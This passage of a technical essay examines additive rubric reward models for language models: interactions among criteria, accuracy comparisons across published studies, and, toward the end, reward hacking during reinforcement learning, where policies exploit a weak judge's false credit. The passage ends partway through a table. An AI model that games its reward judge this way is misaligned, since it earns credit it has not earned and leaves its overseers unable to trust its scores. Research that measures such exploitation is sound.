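**Conditional relevance.** Some criteria apply only to answers that do a certain thing. Lv and colleagues give the example of a penalty for leaving out a disclaimer about medical uncertainty, which should apply mainly when the answer gives clinical advice. In the table, giving advice adds 3 points if the answer says how uncertain the advice is and subtracts 2 points if it doesn't. A sum can't express this because it gives "gives medical advice" a single weight, which can't be both positive and negative.

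A developer can sometimes put the condition inside a component, with a criterion such as "if the answer gives medical advice, it says how uncertain the advice is". The judge then applies the condition before the sum, and the reward is still a sum of its listed components. But the breakdown shows only the judge's verdict, not how the two qualities combined to produce it.

Prerequisites and conditions seem to be common. Lv and colleagues used a language model to look for both in the 5,000 rubrics of HealthBench. On average, a rubric had 11.48 criteria and 10.92 such links between them, and 91.84% of the rubrics had at least one link. Two people checked 180 links from HealthBench and two other benchmarks and accepted 91.7% of them, but nobody measured how many links the model had missed. Of the criteria that depended on another, 30% depended on at least two. If each missing prerequisite reduces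 the credit further, capturing such a case exactly requires a term that combines three or more criteria.

A sum of components cannot express redundancy, where either of two components provides most of the value and having both adds little. Liu, Kadziński and colleagues (2019) give the example of a computer's processor speed and number of cores in *Data-driven preference learning methods for value-driven multiple criteria sorting with interacting criteria*. They say the two together should count for less than the sum of their separate effects, because computers with many cores are usually also fast.

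A sum of components cannot express interaction, where the value of one component depends on whether another is present. For example, telling someone to call an ambulance and telling them to go to the emergency room are redundant, so an answer that says both should score little higher than an answer that says one, even if few answers say both. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (Lan, 2026) criticizes fixed linear weights for failing to capture correlations among the dimensions of a reward, but this confuses interaction with correlation, which is how often components occur together. Correlation makes the weights hard to estimate, but a sum of correlated components can still be exactly right.

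Overlapping criteria can also count the same thing twice, even when they don't interact. In Gunjal and colleagues' rubric about sodium bicarbonate, one criterion gives 5 points for applying the formula for the full correction, and another gives 3 for showing the steps of the same calculation. An answer that meets the second will almost always meet the first. One line of arithmetic can therefore earn most or all of these 8 points, out of a total of 22, while recommending the safe dose earns 5. Lower weights would fix this, but not the problem with the two emergency instructions, because each deserves a large weight when the other is missing.

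A sum of components cannot express excess, where each addition is useful by itself but together they bury the part that matters. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows an answer to an emergency in which the advice to call 911 first appears after 2,165 characters. In another case, about a baby with a fever, one of the physicians' criteria is that the referral not be buried in verbose text. A separate length penalty would not capture this interaction, because it would penalize a long answer to a harmless question as much as one that hides an urgent instruction.

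### What a router can and cannot do

ArmoRM and the mixtures of reward experts change their weights from prompt to prompt. But once the prompt is fixed, the weights wᵢ(x) are fixed numbers, and the proof that I = 0 applies with wᵢ(x) in place of wᵢ. The router can't make clarity count only when this particular answer is right. Training compares answers to the same prompt, so it depends on exactly the differences for which the router supplies no interaction.

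Fan and colleagues distinguish weighting, which rescales each criterion's contribution, from aggregation, which determines how the scores are transformed and combined. Any weighting method can be used with any form of aggregation, so better weights don't remove the limits of a sum.

A very large weight can partly imitate a veto. If the weight on a critical criterion is greater than all the other weights together, every answer that meets the criterion outranks every answer that fails it. In the boric acid rubric, naming the right solvent would have to be worth more than 19 points instead of 5. But when all the answers in a group fail the critical criterion, the remaining criteria still decide which of the wrong answers training favors. The judge's mistakes on the critical criterion also do more harm, because the other criteria can't outweigh them.

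### A close fit that ranks the wrong answer first

An additive reward can fit the data closely and still make a serious mistake. Suppose that answers to a medical question have one critical criterion c, such as giving the right triage decision. There are also twelve extras, e₁ to e₁₂, such as a reminder to drink water. Half the answers meet c, each extra appears in 10% of answers, and all thirteen components are independent. If N is the number of extras in an answer, its true value is

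V = c · (8 + 2N)

A wrong answer is worth 0 whatever it adds. A right one is worth 8, plus 2 for each extra.

The additive reward that minimizes the average squared error is

R = −1.2 + 10.4c + N

The weight on c is 10.4, not 8, because the average right answer has 1.2 extras, which are worth 2.4 points. The weight on each extra is 1, halfway between the 2 points that it adds to a right answer and the 0 that it adds to a wrong one. The fitted weights have absorbed part of the interaction. What remains is

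V − R = 2(c − 0.5)(N − 1.2)

The variance of a yes-or-no component with probability p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for c and 0.09 for each extra. The variance in V therefore divides as follows:

| Part of V | Calculation | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Critical criterion | 10.4² × 0.25 | 27.04 |
| Twelve extras | 12 × 1² × 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Interaction that the sum misses | 2² × 0.25 × (12 × 0.09) | 1.08 |
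| Total | | 29.20 |

The sum explains 28.12 of 29.20, or about 96%. But consider a wrong answer with all twelve extras and a right answer with none:

| Answer | True value | Additive reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, twelve extras | 0 | 10.8 |
| Right, no extras | 8 | 9.2 |

The additive reward ranks the worthless answer first, but a test on ordinary data would almost never reveal this. To outrank a right answer, a wrong one needs at least eleven more extras than the right one has, and only about one answer in 18 billion is wrong and has eleven or more. The reward also orders right answers correctly among themselves, so its accuracy on pairs that differ in true value would be nearly 100%. Training can make these rare wrong answers common, because every extra earns a point whether or not the answer is right.

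The weights also depend on how common each component was in the data. If a fraction q of answers meets c and each extra appears with probability p, the weight on c is 8 + 24p and the weight on each extra is 2q. Every row of the next table uses the same formula for the true value of an answer.

| Answers that meet c | Answers with each extra | Weight on c | Weight on each extra | Variance explained | Extras a wrong answer needs to beat a right one with none |
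|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 10.4 | 1.0 | 96% | 11 |
| 90% | 10% | 10.4 | 1.8 | 97% | 6 |
| 10% | 10% | 10.4 | 0.2 | 96% | Twelve are not enough |
| 50% | 50% | 20.0 | 1.0 | 97% | Twelve are not enough |

The explained variance is nearly the same for all four rewards, although two of them can score a wrong answer with enough extras above a right one and two don't. With data from a better model, fewer extras are enough to cause this mistake. When 90% of the answers are right, the extras nearly always add value, so they get a large weight, and a wrong answer with only six of them outscores a right one.

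The figure "1.0 for each extra" therefore partly describes the sample, and a developer who reads it simply as the value of an extra is mistaken. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) reach the same conclusion about additive models in general in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, and argue that people should specify the data distribution before interpreting the effects.

### Changing the scale

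Whether two components interact can depend on the scale used to measure value. Suppose that good evidence doubles an answer's value and good organization triples it, starting from 1. An answer with both is worth 6, one with only good evidence 2, one with only good organization 3, and one with neither 1, so the interaction is 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2. On a log scale, the interaction is log 6 − log 2 − log 3 + log 1 = 0. The logarithm turns the product into a sum and keeps the answers in the same order, so an additive reward on the log scale ranks every pair correctly.

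A nonzero interaction therefore doesn't show that a sum will misrank answers. Some interactions, however, remain under every change of scale that preserves the order. In the conditional relevance row, advice improves an answer that states its uncertainty and worsens one that doesn't. An additive reward has to move both scores in the same direction when advice is added, and rescaling can't fix this because it never reverses a preference. The preference also reverses between Grabisch and Labreuche's two pairs of students.

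Taking logarithms also fails for a strict veto. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the ordinary reward by a score of 0 or 1 for each rule against reward hacking, so breaking one rule makes the whole reward 0. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, which no finite weight can represent. Replacing 0 with a small positive number gives a large but finite penalty, much like a heavy weight on the critical criterion.

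Taking logarithms doesn't make the twelve-extras example fully additive, even without the zeros. Right answers with none, one and two extras are worth 8, 10 and 12. The natural logarithms of those values are about 2.08, 2.30 and 2.48, so the second extra adds slightly less than the first. Taking logarithms has made the extras interact slightly, which they did not do before.

The choice of scale also affects what training favors. Suppose one policy always writes answers worth 4, while another writes answers worth 1 half the time and 9 the other half. The second has the higher average value (5 against 4), but the first has the higher average logarithm (1.39 against 1.10). A developer who takes logarithms so that the reward stays a sum therefore also makes training favor consistency more.

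### Reading a reward with interactions

Adding interaction terms lets a reward express more, but people can no longer read each term separately. Braziunas and Boutilier show why with a utility made of two terms that share an attribute:

u(x₁, x₂, x₃) = u₁(x₁, x₂) + u₂(x₂, x₃)

If two terms both depend on x₂, adding any function of x₂ to the first and subtracting it from the second leaves every total unchanged, so the same utility can be split into terms in infinitely many ways. In their example, with x₁ fixed, u₁ is 10 at one level of x₂ and 5 at the other. Adding −5 to u₁ at the first level and 5 at the second, and subtracting the same amounts from the second term, changes these values to 5 and 10. Someone who read u₁ alone would then think the second level was better instead of the first.

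A rubric can have the same problem. A reward might give 4 points only to answers that are both right and clear. The same reward can be written as 4 points for being right plus 4 for being clear, minus 4 if the answer is at least one of the two. A clear but wrong answer then gets 4 − 4 = 0, even though the second version lists clarity as worth 4 points by itself.

The review *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) reports that interaction terms can absorb effects that belong to single features, so different starting points in training can lead to different explanations. More data of the same kind won't always show which explanation is right. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) builds two models that agree everywhere in the training region but disagree about which features interact. With four features, one model pairs 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, while the other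 pairs 2 with 3 and 4 with 1.

Lengerich and colleagues propose a convention that makes the breakdown unique for a given data distribution. They count as interaction only the variance that smaller groups of features can't explain, and their algorithm moves everything else into the simpler terms. In the twelve-extras example, this gives the additive fit plus 2(c − 0.5)(N − 1.2). This sum gives the same values as the original formula, 8c + 2cN. The original formula shows that extras are worthless without c, and it stays the same when the data change. Their version shows how much variance each part explains, but it gives every extra a positive effect of its own.

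Another convention requires each term to change in the same direction as the total when an attribute improves. Grabisch and Labreuche describe a utility that never falls when an attribute improves, but whose standard decomposition contains the term −min(x₁, x₂), which can fall. They proved that a 2-additive model with discrete attributes always has a decomposition without such terms if improving an attribute never lowers the total. Such a decomposition would help a reader understand vetoes and prerequisites. The condition can fail for conditional relevance and excess, because an addition that helps one answer can harm another.

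Another option is to report a range instead of a single effect. *Neural Additive Experts* (2026) describes a model whose developers can adjust how additive it is. On simulated data with a complex interaction, a strictly additive model had a prediction error of 1.01, while the more flexible model's error was 0.13. The developers plot the lowest and highest effect each feature value can have, depending on the other features. In the twelve-extras example, the entry for a reminder to drink water would change from "1 point" to "0 to 2 points", and a reader could tell which end applied only by checking whether the triage decision was right.

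## Measuring how much accuracy the additive form costs

A reward model's accuracy usually means the share of answer pairs in which it gives the higher score to the answer that people preferred, so random guessing is 50% accurate. In published comparisons, additive models range from 5 points more accurate than ordinary ones to more than 20 points less accurate. The results vary this much mainly because the comparisons change several things at once.

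Three restrictions separate a readable model from a black box. The score may depend only on readable components, the components may combine only by addition, and training may push them to be sparse or distinct so that they are easier to name. If A stands for accuracy, the total cost splits into three parts:

A_black box − A_final = (A_black box − A_components) + (A_components − A_sum) + (A_sum − A_final)

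A_components is the accuracy of a flexible model, such as a neural network, that sees only the component scores. A_sum is the accuracy of the best sum of the same scores, and A_final is the accuracy after regularization, the extra training terms that make the components sparse or distinct. Suppose an unrestricted model is 80% accurate, and A_components, A_sum and A_final are 76%, 75% and 73%. Restricting the model to readable components then lowers accuracy by 4 points, summing them lowers it by 1 more, and regularization lowers it by another 2. Comparing only the unrestricted and final models would show the total loss of 7 points, but not how much each step contributed.

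| Source of the cost | What the comparison changes | What it should hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Readable components | Whether the model sees the network's full internal state or only the component scores | The network, all the training data, and a flexible way of combining |
| Sum | Whether the combining rule is flexible or additive | The component scores and the labels |
| Regularization | The extra terms in the training loss | The architecture, the network and the data |

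Any of the three drops in accuracy can be negative. When data are scarce, a restriction can raise accuracy by keeping the model from fitting noise. No study discussed here measured all four accuracies on the same data, so the evidence for the three drops comes from different experiments.

### Readable components

The best-known comparison seems to show that readable components help. Wang and colleagues reported in 2024 that ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, an early standard test of reward models. The Bradley-Terry model whose frozen network ArmoRM uses scored 83.6.

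| RewardBench category | Bradley-Terry model | ArmoRM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 96.9 | −2.5 |
| Chat Hard | 65.1 | 76.8 | +11.7 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 92.2 | +4.4 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 97.3 | +10.9 |
| Prior sets (half weight) | 74.9 | 74.3 | −0.6 |
| Overall | 83.6 | 89.0 | +5.4 |

This comparison uses the same network but different training data. ArmoRM had further training on eight datasets of ratings and ten of comparisons. The large gain in the reasoning category may come from this added data, because that category consists of math and coding problems and five of ArmoRM's 19 objectives rate code.

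The form of the model also makes it unlikely that the readable components themselves raised the score. Each ArmoRM objective is a linear function of the internal state h. For a given prompt, their weighted sum is therefore also a linear function of h, apart from a constant that cancels when the model compares two answers:

R(x, y) = u(x) · h(x, y)

The Bradley-Terry model has the same form, but its u is the same for every prompt. ArmoRM is more flexible in letting u change with the prompt, but it restricts u to combinations of 19 named directions. A fair black-box control would let a router choose any u(x) and train it on the same ratings and comparisons. Wang and colleagues report no such control. They list another black-box model built on Llama-3 8B, which reads both answers at once and scored 85.7, so changing the form of a black box can also partly narrow the gap.

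Go and colleagues came closer to a fair test by using the same comparisons and the same language model, Flan-T5-XL, for both their prompted-feature model and an ordinary preference model. Each preference model then picked the best of 16 answers written by a smaller model. Claude 2 compared the pick with a random answer from the same 16, and the win rate is how often Claude 2 preferred the pick.

| Preference model | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, Stanford Human Preferences |
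|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, Flan-T5-XL | 58.8% | 56.4% |
| Prompted features, Flan-T5-XL | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| Prompted features, GPT-3.5 | 81.0% | 67.2% |

On HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with an AI assistant, the readable model's advantage is more than three times its standard error. On Stanford Human Preferences, the Reddit data, the two Flan-T5-XL models differ by less than the error in either figure. The GPT-3.5 row comes from a single trial and also uses a different scoring model, so it is weak evidence of how much accuracy is lost by using readable components.

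Go and colleagues used only 20,000 comparisons from each dataset, which favors a model that fits 14 weights over one that adjusts a network of 3 billion parameters. When they trained ordinary models on separate halves of the data, these models often disagreed about the answers they scored highest. Developers with hundreds of thousands of comparisons may not see the same advantage. A win rate measures how good the chosen answers are, not accuracy on pairs.

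Bravansky and colleagues measured accuracy and win rate for the same kind of model, with GPT-4 scoring the features.

| Features | Accuracy, HH-RLHF | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Accuracy, Reddit | Win rate, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 handwritten | 68.9% | 81% | 65.9% | 56.2% |
| 5 learned | 63.6% | 83% | 61.9% | 65.1% |
| 14 learned | 65.5% | 82% | 65.8% | 68.5% |
| 50 learned | 68.1% | 80% | 67.9% | 55% |

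Accuracy rises with the number of learned features and does not clearly level off by 50. Some of the accuracy lost by using readable components therefore comes from keeping the list short enough to read. The table doesn't include a black-box model, so we can't tell from it how much more accuracy is possible. Results for ordinary reward models on other selections of the Reddit data aren't a fair comparison, because filtering out close or unpopular answers makes the remaining pairs easier to predict.

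### Reproducing a black box with a rubric

A developer who already has an accurate reward model could instead ask how much of its behavior a written rubric can capture. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, tried this at OpenAI with a method called ARGO. It trains a language model by reinforcement learning to write rubrics:

1. The language model writes several candidate rubrics.
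2. A judge uses each rubric to compare pairs of answers.
3. A rubric earns a higher reward when the judge's probabilities of preferring each answer are closer to the reward model's.
4. Training makes high-scoring rubrics more likely, and the system rewrites the prompt using feedback on earlier attempts.

Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models. One learned from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users (Population A), and the other from experts who knew OpenAI's policies well (Population B). For Population A, the rubrics reached about 76% accuracy on held-out pairs, measured as agreement with the reward model. Rubrics trained on the users' own choices reached only about 64%.

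The 76% measures how often the rubrics agree with the reward model, so a developer can't infer from it how often they agree with people. Suppose the reward model matches people's choices on 75% of pairs. Rubrics that disagree with it on 24% of pairs could match people's choices on anywhere from 51% to 99%, depending on how often people side with the rubrics in those disagreements.

Sodhi and colleagues suggest that the 64% is lower because the reward model smooths out noise in people's choices. Their post doesn't make clear whether they scored those rubrics against the reward model or against the users. If they scored them against the users, noise could explain the whole gap. When a fraction η of labels is reversed at random, a model with true accuracy a has a measured accuracy of

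η + (1 − 2η) · a

With a = 0.76 and η = 0.23, this gives 0.64. A rubric that agreed with the reward model on 76% of pairs would therefore agree with users on 64% if those users disagreed with the model at random on 23% of pairs. The lower score would not mean that the rubric was worse.

Both figures come from a judge that reads the whole rubric and decides between the two answers, so neither is the accuracy of a sum. Sodhi and colleagues describe how Population B's rubrics changed as their accuracy rose. The early ones relied on gates, such as capping the overall score at 3 if an answer gave harmful instructions. Later ones gave each category a percentage weight, such as 30% for fulfilling the task and 20% for accuracy. The last and most accurate ones dropped most of the gates and weights and left the combining to the judge.

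This might mean that fixed formulas lose accuracy, but the wording of the criteria changed at the same time. The judge was also given the weights as instructions and may not have followed them exactly, so a program that added up separate scores might have done better or worse.

Losing some agreement may also be an improvement. The Population A rubric describes concrete deliverables as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies" and favors responses that accept the user's premise. In a separate test on web design, the reward model ranked a better-looking page with broken buttons above a page with the same content. Adding a criterion for working buttons would lower the rubric's measured accuracy but improve the reward.

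### The sum

To isolate the accuracy lost by adding component scores, a developer needs to give the same scores to an additive model and to a flexible one. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) did this in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, with 2,000 answers from UltraFeedback. Ten judges each scored one quality, such as truthfulness, clarity or harmlessness. Both models used these scores to predict the overall rating given by a simulated person, played by a language model that followed one of 14 descriptions, such as a child, a professor or a chief executive.

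The additive model fits a smooth curve to each judge's score and adds up the results, so it can't represent interactions between the scores. The flexible model is a small neural network, which can represent them. R² is the share of the variance in the ratings that a model's predictions explain.

| Way of combining the ten judges | R² |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.353 |
| Plain average | 0.498 |
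| Linear regression on a simple score | 0.544 |
| Additive model | 0.575 |
| Neural network | 0.578 |

The neural network beat the additive model by only 0.003, so allowing interactions brought almost no benefit. The plain average did clearly worse, partly because Sprejer and colleagues converted it to the raters' scale by a fixed rule. Their linear regressions on a simple score, such as the average, fitted the scale to the data instead, and that was enough to reach 0.544. Changing the scale doesn't affect which of two answers gets the higher reward, so the remaining gap of about 0.03 is a better guide to how much learned curves and weights improve ranking.

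The near tie is weak evidence that a sum loses no accuracy. Sprejer and colleagues trained on 80% of the examples, which left about 400 for testing. Suppose an interaction accounts for 1% of the variance in the ratings. A network that learned it perfectly would gain 0.01 in R² on average, but with 400 examples the standard error of that gain would be about 0.0065, so the test would often miss it. Learning the interaction is also hard, because ten judges form 45 pairs and the network had only 1,600 training examples.

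The ratings were also noisy, because Sprejer and colleagues took each answer's rating from one of the 14 simulated people, drawn at random. They did not include that person's identity in the models' input, so the models could not distinguish a low rating for a bad answer from a low rating given because the rater was a simulated child. When they used the average of all 14 ratings instead, the additive model reached 0.695 and the network 0.690.

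That cleaner test is better evidence for the additive form, but averaging can hide interactions too. If only the professor treats a false statement as a veto, the interaction in the average is one fourteenth as large as in the professor's own ratings. The judges' instructions also contain some interactions. Any demonstrably false core claim caps the truthfulness score at 0.9 out of 4, however accurate the rest of the answer is. The judge applies this cap before the scores are added, so the additive model doesn't have to represent it.

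Both the judges and the raters were language models, and people may combine qualities differently. A stronger test would use ratings from people, more examples, and answers chosen so that rare combinations, such as a false claim in an otherwise excellent answer, appear often.

### Regularization

The evidence on regularization is cleaner because Wang and colleagues, in their study of sparse mixtures of reward experts, changed only the training loss and kept the network, architecture and data fixed. On the Reddit data, the sparse mixture was right on 70.18% of pairs, the ordinary mixture on 72.88%, and a single reward model on 70.71%. They repeated the comparison with preference-700K, a collection of general preference data, and with votes from LMArena.

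| Data and network | Single reward | Ordinary mixture | Sparse mixture | Cost of regularization, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, 3-billion-parameter Llama | 70.71% | 72.88% | 70.18% | 2.70 |
| 700K, 3-billion-parameter Llama | 83.52% | 84.82% | 83.78% | 1.04 |
| 700K, 8-billion-parameter Qwen | 82.02% | 82.56% | 82.64% | −0.08 |
| LMArena, 3-billion-parameter Llama | 64.56% | 61.10% | 60.22% | 0.88 |

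The last column compares the sparse mixture with the ordinary one because they differ only in their training loss. Compared with the single reward model, the sparse mixture drops only half a point on Reddit but more than four on LMArena. Most of the LMArena drop also occurs in the ordinary mixture, so removing the regularization would not recover most of it.

These losses in accuracy are small enough for chance to matter. The Reddit test has 1,497 pairs, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about 1.2 points. In a separate set of single runs, the ordinary mixture scored 70.67% and the sparse one 69.62%, a gap of 1.05 points instead of 2.70. Label noise also shrinks the measured gaps. By the formula above, randomly reversing 20% of the labels reduces a true difference of 5 points to a measured 3.

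The single runs also suggest that sending each prompt to one expert or a few lowers accuracy only slightly by itself, and that the loss appears when the experts also have to judge answers differently. Wang and colleagues tried 27 combinations of settings for their three added regularization terms. Among the runs where the router was decisive and still used all the experts, those without the term that makes experts disagree scored between 70.3% and 71.4%, while those with it scored between 66.2% and 69.6%.

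One likely reason is that averaging similar experts cancels out their random errors. Averaging distinct experts does this less, and a sparse router hardly averages them, so a prompt sent to the wrong expert gets an inaccurate score. In one run, individual experts' accuracy on the whole test ranged from 55.6% to 67.5%. Wang and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to the router, which often failed to give the most weight to the best expert on academic and professional questions. They also report a loss for each category, but these losses average about 4 points, while the overall loss in the same table is 0.9, so we can't use them to tell how much each category contributed.

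*Beyond Routing Weights* applies the same three terms to each expert's contribution to a decision instead of its router weight. This produced better descriptions of the experts but reduced accuracy a little more, to 0.9 points below the sparse mixture's on 700K and 1.8 points below it on Reddit.

In both studies, every expert is a linear function of the internal state of an already trained reward model. The results therefore measure how much accuracy is lost by dividing an accurate black-box model into distinct parts, not how much a model would lose if it could use only qualities that people had defined in advance.

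### Benchmarks and reproductions

Readable models have done well on public benchmarks. When ArmoRM appeared, it came second in its developers' RewardBench table, behind the 340-billion-parameter HelpSteer2 model. The HelpSteer2 model also adds up named attributes, with weights that its own developers had tuned on RewardBench.

RewardBench 2 is harder than the first version, and the two sets of scores are not comparable. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* ranked SARM, whose components are features from a sparse autoencoder, first in its 2025 comparison.

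| Model | Type | Overall | Factuality | Safety | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARM-4B | Sparse features | 73.6 | 68.5 | 91.3 | 79.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | Language model as judge | 72.3 | 82.9 | 87.3 | 85.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | Ordinary reward model | 71.8 | 69.7 | 94.2 | 71.7 |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | Ordinary reward model | 67.7 | 62.7 | 92.2 | 68.2 |
| ArmoRM | Named attributes | 66.5 | 65.7 | 82.2 | 66.3 |

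SARM scores 1.8 points higher than Skywork-Llama-8B overall, mostly because of Ties, one of the six categories, which uses questions with several correct answers. On factuality, SARM scores slightly lower than Skywork-Llama-8B and 14 points lower than GPT-4.1. ArmoRM scores lower than GRM, an ordinary reward model also built on Llama-3 8B, although the two were trained on different data.

These standings are from 2025 and leave out newer reward models such as Skywork-Reward-V2, one version of which supplied the Qwen network in the sparse-mixture study. They therefore don't show whether a readable model still ranks first.

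The table doesn't show how much accuracy SARM loses by using its features, because it includes no ordinary reward model with the same network and training. The nearest control replaced the pretrained encoder with a randomly initialized layer of the same size, and the overall score fell from 73.6 to 68.4. This shows that the pretrained features are better than random ones, but measuring the loss would require a comparison with the same shortened Llama network with an ordinary linear layer, trained on the same pairs.

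SARM did much worse when another team trained it. *Beyond Routing Weights* (Wang et al., August 2026) reports reproductions alongside the team's own mixtures, in a table that also includes WIMHF, Movva and colleagues' method.

| Model | Accuracy, 700K | Accuracy, Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| SARM | 75.72% | 62.73% |
| WIMHF | 60.43% | 65.47% |
| Sparse mixture | 84.43% | 70.40% |

The single reward model from the earlier study scored 83.52% on 700K, so SARM appears to lose about 8 points there and WIMHF about 23. But the single reward model and the mixtures started from a network that already predicted preferences well, whereas SARM had to learn preferences from about 36,000 pairs, fewer than half of the 80,000 its developers used. SARM's deficit therefore reflects both its features and its weaker starting point.

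WIMHF has only 32 features and doesn't read the prompt. Its developers designed it to describe preference data, so low accuracy matters less than it would for a reward model. Wang and colleagues also tested WIMHF on its own split of the data, and ran both WIMHF and SARM only once. Which of the two scores higher depends on the dataset, so neither column is a reliable ranking of methods.

### Accuracy and harm under training

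In most of the better-controlled comparisons, the additive form lowers accuracy by between zero and three points. Accuracy weights each error by how often it occurs in the test data, and training changes how often it occurs, so these results don't show that an additive reward is almost as safe to train on as an ordinary one.

The size of the change depends on β, the strength of the KL penalty in training. The policy with the highest average reward after this penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

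π₀(y | x) · e^(R(x, y)/β)

where π₀ is the starting model's probability. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a flaw that the reward model mistakes for a merit, so that it scores 10β higher than all the other answers, which score the same. The factor e¹⁰ is about 22,000. After training, flawed answers make up 22.0 / (22.0 + 0.999), or about 96% of what the policy writes.

In a test with answers from the starting model, only about 0.2% of pairs would contain such an answer, so correcting the error could raise accuracy by at most about 0.2 points. That is far too little for any of the tests above to detect. The additive reward in the twelve-extras example has the same weakness, since its only serious mistakes involve answers that almost never appear in ordinary data.

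Ordinary reward models can also have rare errors of this kind, so a black box that is 3 points more accurate than a readable model may be better or worse to train on. The extra points may come from common, harmless distinctions, or from a bias such as the preference for good-looking pages with broken buttons.

Selecting the best of several answers is a mild form of optimization, but even there a more accurate reward model can select worse answers. On the Reddit data, Bravansky and colleagues raised accuracy from 65.8% to 67.9% by increasing the number of learned features from 14 to 50, but the win rate of the selected answers fell from 68.5% to 55%. Some of the fall may be chance, since the standard errors in Go and colleagues' similar test were about 4 points, but the most accurate model in the comparison had the lowest win rate.

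The same problem affects decisions about which components to keep. The harmlessness judge was among the three that contributed least to Sprejer and colleagues' additive model. Removing it would probably have lowered R² only slightly, perhaps because few of the answers were harmful. But a policy trained without it could write harmful answers much more often, and the remaining reward might not penalize them.

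Policy training is the more direct test, but few of these studies include it. Wang and colleagues trained policies on a sparse mixture before and after adapting it to a particular taste. With the adapted mixture, the policy won 53.0% of comparisons on creativity and lost 45.5%. This shows that the adaptation carried over to the policy, but they didn't train a matching policy on an ordinary reward model.

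To measure how the additive form affects the trained policy, a developer could train one policy on the additive reward and another on the black-box reward, keeping both at the same KL divergence from the same starting model. People would then compare the two policies' answers without knowing which reward each policy was trained on. The developer could also measure each reward model's accuracy on these answers to see whether errors that were rare in the original test had become common.

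## How training exploits misjudged and missing criteria

A policy in training gains from any mistake that raises its reward. A judge may credit an answer for something the answer doesn't do, or the answer may get worse in a way no criterion covers. Supporters of readable components hoped the components would leave fewer such mistakes to exploit, and an early test seemed to confirm this.

### An early test in favor of readable components

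In 2023, Go and colleagues tested whether their prompted-feature models were harder to exploit than ordinary preference models. They used two existing preference models, trained on large datasets, as a stand-in for true quality. These "gold" models labelled pairs of answers, and Go and colleagues trained both kinds of model on the labels. A small language model then wrote up to 256 answers to each of 100 prompts, and each trained model picked the answer it scored highest.

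The more answers a model can choose from, the higher it scores its pick. The gold score shows whether the picks are also getting better. If it rises less than the model's own score, the model is increasingly picking answers that it overrates. The gap between the two scores grew for every model, but it was smaller and opened later for the prompted-feature models. Go and colleagues credit the features, which they chose to be meaningful, and the small number of weights, which leaves little room to fit noise.

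This is a mild test, however, because picking the best of 256 answers makes any particular answer at most 256 times as likely as before. An exploit that the starting model writes once in a million answers would still appear less than once in 3,900. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. The model writing the answers also never learned from the scores, so it couldn't adapt to the scorer. With GPT-3.5 as the scorer, the test stopped at 16 answers.

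### Measuring false credit during training

In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI tested rubric rewards under reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with rubrics from RubricHub, using about 12,500 medical prompts in some runs and about 19,800 science prompts in others. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open model from OpenAI. The other settings were the same.

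A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded answers on the same criteria but was not used in training. The table compares the two judges with the panel's majority verdict on answers from the untrained policy. "Wrong passes" is the share of all verdicts in which the judge passed a criterion that the panel failed.

| Training judge | Agreement, medicine | Wrong passes, medicine | Agreement, science | Wrong passes, science |
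|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |

To follow false credit during training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the policy's answers to 300 test prompts every 25 steps. They looked at newly credited criteria, which the training judge passed at one checkpoint but had failed at the checkpoint before. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

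exploitation rate = Σ wₖ Nₖ Jₖ / Σ wₖ Nₖ

Nₖ is 1 if criterion k is newly credited, Jₖ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it, and the sums run over all test prompts. Suppose the judge newly credits three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the panel unanimously rejects only the first. The exploitation rate is then 5/10, or 50%.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Mahmoud and colleagues regard these figures as lower bounds because a single dissenting panel member excludes a case from the count.

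The levels of this rate are hard to interpret by themselves. Criteria whose verdict has just changed include many borderline cases, so the rate starts well above the judge's overall error rate. It can also rise when the policy runs out of real improvements to make, even if false credit doesn't increase.

Other measurements show that the medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini did get worse later in training. Its reward from the panel rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's reward kept rising. Its HealthBench score, graded by GPT-4.1, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.316 on HealthBench at that same step.

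Using a larger policy doesn't prevent exploitation. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the panel gave them higher rewards, but the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

### Three kinds of judging error

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 false credits from the four main runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the judges' explanations and described why the training judge had made the mistake, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three kinds.

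One of their medical criteria shows the difference. It requires an answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. The answers in the table are made-up examples, and each should fail this criterion.

| Kind of error | Share of false credits | Answer that a judge might wrongly pass |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | "Plasma volume increases more than red cell mass." |
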